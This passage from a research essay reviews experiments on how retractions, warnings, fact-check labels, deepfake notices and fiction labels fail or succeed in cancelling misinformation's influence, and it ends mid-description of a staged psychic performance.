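The residual shares are accurate only if people who never read the claim would not mention old age. The second experiment supports this, because students who read from the start that the passengers were hockey players never mentioned it. The last row uses that experiment's own no-retraction group, which averaged 4.64.

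A retraction alone reduced the claim's influence by about a fifth, which was not statistically significant. The general warning did not reduce it significantly more. But with 25 students per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about d = 0.8 or larger, so these results do not show that general warnings are useless. Among students who remembered the retraction, the general warning reduced references to old age.

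The specific warning nearly halved the number of references to the retracted information, compared with a retraction alone. Students who read the warning wrote about as much as the others and recalled the facts equally well, so they had not simply become more cautious about answering. But only the specific warning included a request not to use outdated information, and some of its advantage may come from that request rather than from a better understanding of the effect.

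In the second experiment, 17 of the 42 students who received both the specific warning and the replacement still referred to old age at least once. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang added some of these students after a first look at the data, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the original 25 showed the same pattern.

Students might also keep relying on the claim because they distrust the correction, which would be a reasonable response rather than a failure of memory. The researchers asked 17 of the students whether they believed the correction. Ten did, and seven doubted it or were unsure. Both groups averaged 1.3 references to old age, so believing the correction made no apparent difference, but 17 people are too few to rule out distrust.

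These results give each explanation some support. The specific warning worked without any replacement, as the retrieval account predicts, and adding a replacement helped further, as the gap account predicts. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang think a warning mainly helps people to mark the claim as outdated while reading and to check their memories before answering.

People who disregard information when making one judgement may still be influenced by it in another. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang cite a 1990 experiment by Schul and Manzury in which mock jurors set aside inadmissible testimony when judging a defendant's guilt, but the testimony still affected how aggressive they thought he was. Similarly, a Character.AI user might reject the Therapist character's claim that her sister resents her and still feel colder towards her sister.

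### Warnings before and after

In *How do forewarnings and post-warnings affect misinformation reliance?* (2024), Buczel and colleagues ran two experiments with 337 participants. They compared warnings given before the story, between the claim and the retraction, and just before the questions. Only the warning before the story reduced reliance on the claim, which fits the idea that warnings work mostly by changing how people read. The protection weakened within a week even though participants still remembered the retraction, which is hard to explain by forgetting alone.

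van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. In two preregistered experiments with 657 and 427 participants, they measured attitudes and intentions instead of inferences. Corrections after the false information reduced its effects, while notices beforehand did not do so significantly. False information that put its subject in a bad light was especially hard to correct.

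The experiments differed in design as well as outcome. In those by Buczel and colleagues, everyone also read a retraction, so the early warning prepared people for a correction that they then received. A banner at the top of a chat is usually the only notice users get, because nobody tells them after the conversation which statements were false.

The effect of a retraction can also depend on whether people accept it. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) studied inoculation, which prepares people for misleading information before they encounter it. Inoculated participants relied less on the false claim when the retraction came from a highly credible source, but the source's credibility made no difference for participants who had not been inoculated.

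Warnings work better on eyewitnesses. In a typical experiment, people watch an event, read a misleading account of it, and then answer questions about what they saw. According to *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, many kinds of warning reliably reduce the errors that such accounts cause, even when the warning comes after the account. The most effective warnings reveal the study's real purpose. Warnings probably work better here because a witness who rejects the misleading account still has her own memory of the event, whereas a reader who stops believing in the paint and gas has no other explanation for the fire.

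### What the averages measure

Researchers can measure the success of a correction in two ways. If a claim raises average belief from 50 to 60 and a correction lowers it to 57, the *correction effect* is the 3-point drop and the *persistence effect* is the 7 points that remain. The *residual share* is the persistence effect divided by the sum of both effects, which is 70% in this example.

| Meta-analysis | Measure | Average |
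|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (2017) | Correction effect | d = 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Chan and colleagues (2017) | Persistence effect | d = 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) | Persistence effect | r = −0.05, or about 0.10 in d |
| Chan and Albarracín (2023) | Correction effect | d = 0.39 |
| Chan and Albarracín (2023) | Both, with persistence counted as negative | d = 0.19 (not significant) |

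The 2017 averages imply a residual share between 0.36 and 0.48. This estimate is rough because the two averages may not come from the same experiments.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrected misinformation had a much smaller lasting effect, only just distinguishable from zero. By their estimate, the average correction returns people's beliefs almost to what they would have been without the misinformation.

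Both teams estimated how much influence remains after a correction, so the choice of measure does not explain most of the gap between their results. The mix of studies probably explains more. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it repeatedly, or when time had passed before the correction. Corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's view of the world, or come from the original source of the claim. An average therefore depends heavily on which of these conditions the pooled experiments created.

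Selective publication may also have inflated the older estimates. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) report that published experiments on persistence include suspiciously few small effects and those on correction include suspiciously few failures, possibly because researchers leave such results unpublished. They had noticed similar biases in the 2017 data.

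That reply is part of a dispute over the 2023 meta-analysis of false claims about science, which covered 205 effects and 60,861 people. Chan and Albarracín had concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler and colleagues objected that this result came from pooling two different kinds of effect. The pooled figure counts each correction effect as positive and each persistence effect as negative. If a claim raises belief from 50 to 60 and a correction lowers it to 55, the correction effect is 5 and the persistence effect is −5. They average zero, which makes the correction look useless even though it removed half of the claim's influence.

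Chan and Albarracin defend pooling the two effects because only 28% of the experiments measured both, so choosing one would have meant discarding many studies. They also say that the publication biases run in opposite directions and partly cancel when the effects are combined, and that they never claimed corrections do nothing. Of the 52 later papers examined, Butler and colleagues had counted 18 that cited the work as evidence that corrections are ineffective, whereas Chan and Albarracin count six.

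Most of this disagreement is about what it means for a correction to work. Both sides accept the separate correction effect of 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), which shows that corrections of scientific claims reduce belief. Judging whether they also cancel the claim's influence requires the persistence effect by itself, which can't be read from the pooled figure.

### Labels from fact-checkers

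The results for warnings on social media posts are more encouraging. In 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false posts, and others saw no warnings. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Even among participants who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by 12.9% and willingness to share fell by 16.7%.

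These percentages measure the drop in total belief, not the residual share of the headline's influence. Suppose 30% of people believe a false headline without a label and 22% believe it with one, a reduction of about a quarter. If 15% would have believed the claim without seeing the headline, then the headline persuaded 15% of people without the label and 7% with it. The residual share is 0.47, so the label removed about half of the headline's influence. The actual residual share can't be calculated without a group that never saw the headlines.

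The questions researchers ask may explain the success of fact-checkers' labels better than the labels' timing does. Labels appear alongside the claim, before a reader has drawn conclusions from it, but immediate retraction did not help in the warehouse experiment. Headline experiments typically ask people whether the headline itself is accurate, which reminds them of the label. Johnson and Seifert asked about explosions and insurance, so their students had to think of the retraction without a reminder. People outside a laboratory are more often in the students' position, since they use what they have read to decide something else.

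False information does not always keep its influence after people learn it is false. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment that found no continued influence, a result the paper calls rare but not unprecedented.

### Doubting the source and rejecting the claim

A retraction, a fact-checker's label and a warning on a deepfake video all identify a particular item as false. Many disclaimers instead give people a reason to doubt the source, which seems to be less effective.

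Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, compared the two approaches with 292 Americans who read invented news articles. In one article, a researcher claimed that a blood pressure drug also treated the symptoms of menopause. A gynaecologist then told some readers that the claim was entirely false, and told others that the drug's maker had secretly funded the researcher. The funding disclosure reduced reliance on the claim, but by less than the correction did, and the two together reduced it most. Every version also told readers to disregard the original information, which helped the funding disclosure in a way that an ordinary label would not be helped.

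Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran a similar comparison with text from a chatbot. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either a one-sided, ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics or an unrelated article. One group then saw ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Another group first read a passage about how AI systems absorb human biases and invent facts. Everyone rated statements such as the claim that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would benefit all of society.

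The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but neither it nor the notice significantly reduced the article's influence on their reasoning. If the groups were about equal in size, the reported statistics imply that about 90% of the influence remained after each. The estimate is imprecise, and the notice could have removed anywhere from none of the influence to half of it.

In a second experiment with 620 people, some participants read a debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it gave the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. The same calculation gives a residual share of about 0.57 for the debunking, 0.70 for a longer passage about the flaws of AI, and 0.24 for both together. The debunking reduced reliance significantly, both alone and combined with the passage. The passage alone did not, but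 the difference between the debunking and the passage was not significant. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the passage became suspicious but knew too little economics to tell which arguments were wrong.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Corrections overall had an effect of d = 0.82 on belief, compared with 0.28 for those that focused on the source's credibility.

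The notices "This is AI" and "this is a character" give people even less information than these attacks on a source, because neither shows whether a particular claim is false. When the user who confided in the Therapist character later decides whether to go home for the holidays, she has no retraction to remember and no other account of her sister's behaviour to replace the character's.

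## Warnings that a video is a deepfake

A deepfake is a video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they never said or did. A notice that a particular video is a deepfake is a falsity warning, so it should work better than most disclaimers, especially when viewers read it before they watch. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who makes a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Such rules rest on the unstated assumption that people can disregard a video once they know it is fake.

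### The bribe and the burger

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this assumption in three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, Americans read a brief introduction to John Carter, an invented local government official, and then watched a 60-second video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe. An actor played Carter in the genuine version. The deepfake used the same script, but software had replaced the actor's face with another man's. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

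Before watching the deepfake, some viewers read a specific warning "that this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". A short definition of deepfakes followed both warnings. After the video, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), and explained their answer. The midpoint, "impossible to say", is the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

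The first experiment had only two groups. People who saw the deepfake after the specific warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for those who saw the control video. They also thought Carter less suitable for public office. The warning had not cancelled the video's effect, but because no group saw the deepfake without a warning, the experiment could not measure how much of the effect the warning had removed. The second experiment added an unwarned group and several others.

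| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | −0.29 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% | 1 |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 62.5% | 0.42 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% | 0.37 |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 89.7% | 1 |
| Genuine | Generic | 1.49 | 82.1% | 0.72 |
| Genuine | Specific (wrongly applied) | 1.29 | 65.8% | 0.64 |

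The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, so the residual share is 0.91 ÷ 2.43, or about 0.37. The warning removed more than half of the effect, a better result than most advertising labels achieved. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 34 to 48 people, and the reported statistics are compatible with a share from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Counting the people who judged Carter guilty because of the video, instead of averaging the ratings, gives a share of 0.48.

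The researchers also excluded anyone who could not recall where Carter said the money was. This check removed 29 of the 222 people who started the first experiment and 49 of the 338 who started the second. Some of them may have stopped listening because they had just read that the video was fake, so the results may leave out people on whom the warning worked.

The third experiment used British participants and a different kind of offence. In a two-minute video, an invented vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer appeared to confess to her followers that she had eaten meat. This time the researchers generated the whole deepfake with AI, from a three-minute recording of the actor telling another story. Among people who saw it without a warning, 87.5% believed, based on the video, that someone had seen Palmer eating a burger. The specific warning reduced this to 56.0%. There was no control video,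 so the share of the effect that remained after the warning is a guess. It was about half if people who heard no confession would have answered "impossible to say" and if the unwarned deepfake was as convincing as the genuine video.

### Viewers who believed the warning

The video still influenced many viewers who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 53.8% still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it, compared with 12.0% of the control group. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all the warned viewers. In the second experiment, the 47 people who read either warning and thought the video was fake gave an average rating of 0.43, for a residual share of about 0.30. In the third, half of the 30 people who believed the warning still relied on the video.

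These figures are striking, but the people counted as having "believed" include those who answered that the video was "maybe" a deepfake. Someone who is 70% sure that a confession is fake has good reason to remain somewhat suspicious of the man confessing. If she discounts the video in proportion to her confidence, her residual share will be 0.30. A better test would look only at people who were certain that the video was fake, but the published averages do not separate them from the rest. The researchers also could not assign belief at random, so the believers may have differed from the control group in other ways.

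Many viewers seem to have relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of the 52 believers in the first experiment, 22 mentioned the warning when explaining why they thought the video was fake, while 32 mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw. Of the 75 warned viewers, 10 gave the warning as their only reason for not finding Carter guilty.

Forgetting the warning is an unlikely explanation, since the questions came straight after the video. People can also remember such labels well. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports an experiment in which 204 people saw labelled videos of President Biden and later correctly recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes as fake. The experiment measured memory, though, and viewers can remember a label and still think worse of Biden.

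### What generic warnings do to genuine video

The generic warning reduced Carter's guilt rating almost as much as the specific one, without persuading people that the deepfake was fake. It also reduced the effect of the genuine confession video by 28%. Viewers who read the warning seem to have become less willing to rely on any video.

Part of this caution is reasonable. If fakes are common and people can't spot them, people should be less sure of what they see. But when most videos are genuine, a warning that lowers confidence in all of them will mostly make people doubt true evidence.

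Generic warnings can do harm without helping most people identify the fakes. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested 1,093 people in Britain, using clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of people who watched one deepfake and four genuine clips noticed something odd, compared with 34.1% of those who watched five genuine clips. Another group was told beforehand that at least one of the five videos was fake. Only 21.6% of this group selected only the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

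Research on voters has found a similar effect. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) ran two survey experiments on general information about deepfakes. Lewis and colleagues report that this information made people more likely to disbelieve the video that came with it, whether or not the video was real. Deepfakes may create such doubts even without a warning. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Chadwick describes an experiment with 2,005 British adults that used versions of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. According to the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, this experiment showed that deepfakes can make people trust news less.

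Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using generic warnings. Specific warnings also do harm when they are wrong. The specific warning removed 36% of the genuine confession's effect, which suggests a politician caught on camera could gain a good deal by calling the recording a deepfake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

### A fake witness

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), including Clark and Lewandowsky, report two larger experiments that used an accusation instead of a confession. They recruited 1,250 people in Britain for each. Everyone read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run crash, with remarks on road safety by a local politician, Christian Whittaker. The control group saw nothing else. The rest watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying she had seen Whittaker driving the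 car. About half of them first read that the video had "been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was "likely to be false".

In the first experiment, the woman spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. People thought Whittaker more guilty when she spoke with the Indian accent, and thought that video less likely to be fake. The researchers had expected British listeners to trust the Indian accent less, which would make the warning work better. Perhaps British listeners notice the flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. The warning lowered guilt ratings about equally for both accents, but people who had read it still thought Whittaker more guilty than the control group did. The reported statistics imply a residual share of about 0.6.

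The scoring probably inflated this figure. Half of the guilt score came from written answers, which received −3 if they did not mention Whittaker and 0 if they mentioned him with doubt. So a warned viewer who wrote that a dubious video had blamed Whittaker scored 3 points more on that answer than someone in the control group who had never thought of him. But Spearing and colleagues report comparable results from the rating questions alone, and they used only ratings in the second experiment.

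That experiment attacked the witness's credibility more directly. Before the podcast clip, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The residual shares below are again rough estimates from the reported statistics, with the effect of the doctor's video without a warning set at 100%.

| Witness | Without the warning | With the warning |
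|---|---|---|
| Respected doctor | 1 | 0.7 |
| Socialite with fraud convictions | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The attack on the witness reduced the video's influence but did not make the warning more effective. The warning removed about a third of the effect when the witness was the doctor, but only about a fifth when she was the socialite. Even with both the attack and the warning, about half of the original effect remained. Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers who reject the accusation still have no culprit, much as readers of the warehouse story had no cause for the fire.

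The introductions should have made no difference to viewers who fully accepted the warning. If the video is fake, the woman never accused Whittaker, so her criminal record has no bearing on whether he was driving. Yet the statistics imply that even warned viewers thought Whittaker less guilty if they had heard about her fraud convictions, apparently because they were still judging her credibility as a witness.

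The warning in these experiments appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Labels on social media are easier to miss, so they may well have less effect.

### Whether viewers were judging a story

John Carter is fictional, so the question of whether he took a bribe makes sense only within the researchers' story. Viewers could understand that story in two ways. In one, someone has forged a video of an official, and viewers know nothing about his honesty. In the other, Carter does confess, and the warning only describes how the researchers made the video. A viewer who understands the story the second way and answers "guilty" has not made a mistake.

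Clark and Lewandowsky raise this problem themselves, calling it "nested fiction", and accept that they can't rule it out. They point out that few filmgoers would find a character innocent of his on-screen crimes just because the film is fictional. They offer this as a reason to trust experiments with invented scenarios, but it also supports the objection. Filmgoers rightly disregard the fact that a film is fiction when they judge its characters, and some participants may have disregarded the warning in the same way.

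The control groups resolve only part of the objection. They read the same introduction and watched the same man in the bar but heard no confession, and their average answer was close to "impossible to say". So neither the setting nor the question made Carter look guilty. But their answers can't show how viewers who heard the confession understood it.

The warning removed more than half of the video's effect. It should have changed nothing if everyone had treated the confession as part of the plot, so some viewers must have thought the warning mattered. However, the average share of the effect that remained, 0.37, could mean that every viewer discounted the confession by 63%, in which case people are bad at discounting a known fake. It could also mean that 37% of viewers took the confession as part of the plot and everyone else disregarded it completely, in which case people are perfectly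 good at discounting a known fake.

The written explanations don't resolve the question either. Clark and Lewandowsky report that participants discussed the evidence within the scenario and that none seemed unsure about its fictional structure. But a viewer who was just following the plot would not have felt unsure. One answer they quote, "He admitted that he took the money", fits both readings.

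Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem, because viewers have opinions about those politicians outside any story. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers et al., 2026) reports one such experiment in the United States and the Netherlands. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study, which followed more than 3,000 adults over a week in 2021. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigrants. Other participants saw a genuine speech.

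Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among the politicians' earlier supporters. A fact-check straight after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not repair the politician's reputation. General advice on spotting false news, which some participants read beforehand, had almost no effect. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week.

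This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to invented characters. But nobody learned before watching that the particular video was fake, so the study did not directly test a deepfake warning. The researchers also measured what people thought of the politicians, and an unpleasant video might lower someone's opinion of Pelosi without convincing them that she had said those things.

Fact-checks worked better in another experiment. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed some of 2,085 participants fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal involving sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos damaged attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, but a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes eliminated it. The difference may be partly due to what the fact-checks said. According to Petrova, those in the American and Dutch study refuted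 the statements in the videos point by point. This does less for a politician's reputation than showing that she never made the statements.

A better test would ask about a real person and a fact that researchers can check. Suppose a little-known councillor agrees to appear in a deepfake that shows her admitting she missed most of last year's meetings. Some participants see no video, some see the deepfake without a warning, and some see it after a specific warning. Everyone then estimates how many meetings she attended, with a cash bonus for close estimates to encourage them to answer about the real councillor rather than a character. Researchers could also ask viewers what happens in the video, to see whether they can distinguish its plot from the facts.

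## Fiction and staged performances that people know are not real

Viewers of the John Carter videos may have disagreed about whether they were judging a forged recording or following a plot. Novels leave less room for this confusion, because people who buy them know without a warning that the story is made up. If a novel still changes what a reader thinks about the real world, a missed or misunderstood disclaimer can't be the reason.

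Stories convey facts about the story world and claims about the real world, and they may also change the reader's values or feelings. In a hypothetical novel about a nurse in a cholera outbreak, the nurse's theft of morphine is a fact of the story world, while the spread of cholera through dirty water is a claim about the real world. The novel may also leave the reader with more sympathy for addicts.

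The word "fiction" on the cover means that the nurse and her theft are invented. The claim about cholera may or may not be true, since fiction can contain facts, and sympathy is neither true nor false. To test whether people discount fiction when they should, researchers therefore use stories with errors that readers could recognise.

### Errors that readers take from stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories that contained statements about the real world. Houts (2021), who adapted the stories for the master's thesis *Facts from Fiction*, describes three versions of each statement. For example, a character might claim to have sailed across "the Pacific Ocean, the largest ocean in the world", say the same of the Atlantic, or mention the largest ocean in the world without naming it. After an unrelated puzzle, participants took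 a general knowledge test with questions such as which ocean is the largest.

True statements in the stories helped readers answer questions correctly, and false ones led them to give wrong answers. Readers knew they were using the stories, but reading a statement also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment, even when it was false. A reader who believes she has always known that the Atlantic is the largest ocean has no reason to think of the story or remember that it was fiction.

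Knowing the right answer did little to protect readers from errors in the stories. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues tested participants' knowledge two weeks before they read the stories. Participants still repeated errors that contradicted what they had known. They picked up these errors just as often as errors about things they had not known, according to Fazio (2018) in *Why you stink at fact-checking*.

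This complicates the view that corrected information keeps influencing people because the correction leaves an event without a cause. Readers of the warehouse story who stopped blaming the paint and gas had no other explanation, whereas these readers already had the right answer in memory. Fazio calls the failure to use such knowledge "knowledge neglect". The standard demonstration is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" In the original study, 80% of participants failed to notice the mistake, although they knew that the ark was Noah's and had read a warning that some questions would contain errors.

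Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, measured how much false claims in a story affect what readers judge to be true. They gave 28 students a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters also discussed 16 general topics. Each student read the true version of half the claims and the false version of the rest, for example that seat belts do not save lives or that mental illness is contagious. Other students had compared the two versions of each claim beforehand, and on average 92% had picked the true one. After reading, the students judged whether statements were true "in everyday life".

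People who read the story made mistakes on 29.4% of the topics it got wrong and on 14.5% of those it got right. A separate group, who read an unrelated detective story, also made mistakes on 14.5%. The story's false statements doubled the error rate on topics that most students understood, even though the story was plainly fictional.

Some readers may have had a reason to change their minds. The characters argued for their claims, for instance by pointing out that a seat belt can trap someone who needs to get out of a car quickly, and that argument is just as strong when the speaker is imaginary. The experiment shows that fiction can mislead people, but because nobody read the same text believing it was factual, it can't show how much more the story would have misled them without the fictional frame.

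### Warnings and fact-checking

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested whether warnings keep readers from picking up errors in stories. In their first experiment, they warned students that the stories contained errors, either before or after they read them. Neither warning made students rely less on the stories. In the second, every student received a warning, and some read stories simple enough for an 11-year-old. The simpler stories should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes, but they repeated just as many as the students who read the other stories.

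In the third experiment, students checked for errors throughout the story, pressing a key whenever they noticed one. This reduced the number of errors they later repeated, but did not eliminate them. Dreyer (2013), summarising the experiments in a *Research Bulletin*, reports that students later repeated about 5% of the errors they had identified. They also missed many errors. According to Fazio, readers in a task of this kind caught about 30% of the errors, although their knowledge should have let them catch at least 70%.

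Drawing attention to a doubtful passage does not make people check it. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed some true and some false phrases in red and asked readers to evaluate them. Readers became more likely to repeat the false phrases on a later test, even those that contradicted well-known facts. According to *Experiencing misinformation* (Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues, 2022), one group had also read that "authors of fiction often take liberties with certain facts". This warning resembles the notices on character platforms, and it did not stop readers from learning the errors. Fazio reports that playing recorded stories more slowly, to give listeners time to think, also backfired.

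Rapp and colleagues gave another 28 students the kidnapping story and a pencil, and told them to correct anything inaccurate. These students made mistakes on 18.5% of the topics the story had got wrong, compared with 29.4% for students who had only read it. With the detective story as the baseline, about 27% of the kidnapping story's misleading effect remained.

The true figure could be quite different, because the two groups were small, the researchers tested them in separate experiments, and the difference between them was significant in only one of the three analyses. On average, the students corrected about half of the eight false claims. They later made mistakes on 10.7% of the claims they had corrected and 26.4% of those they had missed, the latter being nearly the same rate as among students who had not checked anything. Editing may not explain the whole difference, because students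 were probably more likely to correct the claims they knew most about.

Even so, these experiments suggest a weakness in standing notices. A reader who knows that a story may contain errors still has to check each statement against what she knows, and most readers seem not to do so unless told to. Discounting false statements also takes effort. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, describe an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in which people read crime reports and then sentenced the robbers. Participants knew that everything printed in red was false, but those who had to do a second task while reading still recommended longer sentences when the red text made the crime sound worse.

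### How people keep fiction apart

In one experiment in *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991), Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice found that invented facts from short stories affected readers' judgements about the real world. In a second, readers' memories of those facts remained partly separate from the rest of their knowledge. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers form "hybrid representations", which belong partly to the story and partly to what the readers believe.

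*Memory of fictional information* (2023), a theoretical paper, proposes three ways people mostly keep fiction separate from fact. They can judge whether the content is plausible, recall where they came across it, or remember it as something linked to the idea of fiction. Each can fail separately. A story's false claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean may seem plausible, and people answering a quiz question about oceans have no reason to recall where they came across the claim.

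Research on accidental plagiarism, which Marsh and Yang also review, shows most clearly how the question people are asked affects whether they use what they know about a source. Students suggested improvements to their university and came back a week later. They seldom claimed someone else's idea as their own when researchers asked who had come up with each one, but they plagiarised much more when asked to think of new ideas. They often had the information about the source but didn't use it because the task didn't call for it.

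People are better at rejecting stories that are obviously unreal. Fazio notes that a story will not convince readers that Pluto is the largest planet, though it can convince many that Saturn is. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*, researchers put the same kinds of facts into a realistic story and a fantasy. Readers learned fewer false facts from the fantasy but just as many true ones. These readers seem to have become more selective, whereas the generic deepfake warning made people trust a genuine confession less. Perhaps an unfamiliar world, unlike a realistic setting, prompts readers to ask which parts of it are also true in the real world.

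Untrustworthy narrators have produced less consistent results. In some experiments, readers repeated fewer errors when the narrator had a poor memory or little expertise. Houts had narrators begin with two true statements or two absurd ones, such as a claim that the Pilgrims sailed on the *Titanic*. After the absurd openings, readers benefited less from a true statement later in the story but were not noticeably better at resisting a false one.

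### Absorption and the label "fiction"

Testing whether readers learn facts about oceans from a story measures only a small part of what stories do. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that stories change people's beliefs through transportation, which is absorption in a story through attention, imagery and emotion. An absorbed reader pictures the scene and worries about the characters, so she has less attention left to object to what she reads. She also may not want to object, because that would interrupt a story she is enjoying.

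Green and Brock had people read stories, including one in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl in a shopping centre. More absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, and in one experiment they found fewer false notes when asked to look for them. These readers may have been sympathetic to the story's message from the start, so Green and Brock also used instructions to vary how absorbed readers became. Readers whose instructions made them less absorbed moved less towards the story's view.

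Transportation into a story could also protect people from some errors. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* points out that readers who are following a plot attend to how events and characters relate, and may never take in an incidental false fact. An absorbed reader might therefore pick up a story's false picture of psychiatric patients but miss its false claim about which ocean is the largest.

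To measure the effect of a fiction label, researchers have to give everyone the same story and vary only the label. Green and Brock did this and found that calling the story fact or fiction generally did not change how absorbed people were or what they came to believe. In 1999, Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung had likewise found that a story was about equally persuasive whether it was labeled news or fiction.

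These studies found no difference between labels, but they could have missed one because stories have fairly modest effects to begin with. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis found that exposure to a story had an average correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it, 0.19 with attitudes, 0.17 with intentions and 0.23 with behaviour, though the behaviour figure came from only five studies. A correlation of 0.17 or 0.19 is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.35 to 0.4. If a fiction label removed half of such an effect, an experiment would need nearly 500 people under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. The largest of Green and Brock's four experiments had 274 people in total. Braddock and Dillard's own comparisons of fictional and factual stories gave mixed results, so the share of a story's effect that remains under a fiction label might be 1 or a good deal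 lower.

A fiction label can also make people more receptive. *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* reports a randomised trial in which everyone watched the same filmed interview, but some believed it was real and others believed it was fictional. Absorption did not differ between the groups. Those who thought the interview was real paid more attention and enjoyed it more, but those who thought it was fictional were more willing to identify and sympathise with an immoral man, though not necessarily to approve of what he had done.

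The authors call this a "fictive pass". People may allow themselves feelings about an invented wrongdoer that they would resist having about a real one, because there is no real victim. Sympathy for a character may not extend to real people who do the same things, and the trial did not show that it does. But a notice meant to distance people from a character may remove one of their reasons for keeping that distance, which is a concern for anyone who relies on such notices in role-play with a chatbot.

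### A magician posing as a medium

Readers of a novel can reasonably suppose that some of it is true. A magician's performance is a harder test of whether people discount what they know is fake. Once they know that he is only pretending to talk to the dead, his success is no evidence that anyone can, so the show should not change their belief in psychics.

Kuhn and colleagues staged such a performance at open days at Goldsmiths, University of London, for sixth-form students, most of them aged 16 or 17. The main analysis included 225 students.

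1. **First questionnaire.** Students rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "It is possible to communicate with the dead." The analysis used the items on psychic powers.
2. **Introduction.** The experimenter told everyone that the university's researchers had tested many supposed psychics, and that a man named Cyril had passed most of the preliminary tests.
3. **Warning.** Each student turned to a page in a booklet. By random assignment, 71 found no warning there. Another 77 read a general warning that Cyril was "not a real psychic but a professional magician" and that they were about to see his illusions. The remaining 77 read a specific warning, which also explained that he would use confederates, electronic devices such as a Bluetooth dice, and general statements that fit almost anyone.
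4. **Performance.** Cyril "read" the colours that volunteers had chosen on a dice and got four out of five right, with one deliberate miss for realism. He then contacted the dead father of a young woman in the audience, guessing that his name was Zack when it was Jack. She became more and more emotional. She was working with him.
5. **Second questionnaire.** Students rated how Cyril had done it and answered the questions about psychic powers again.

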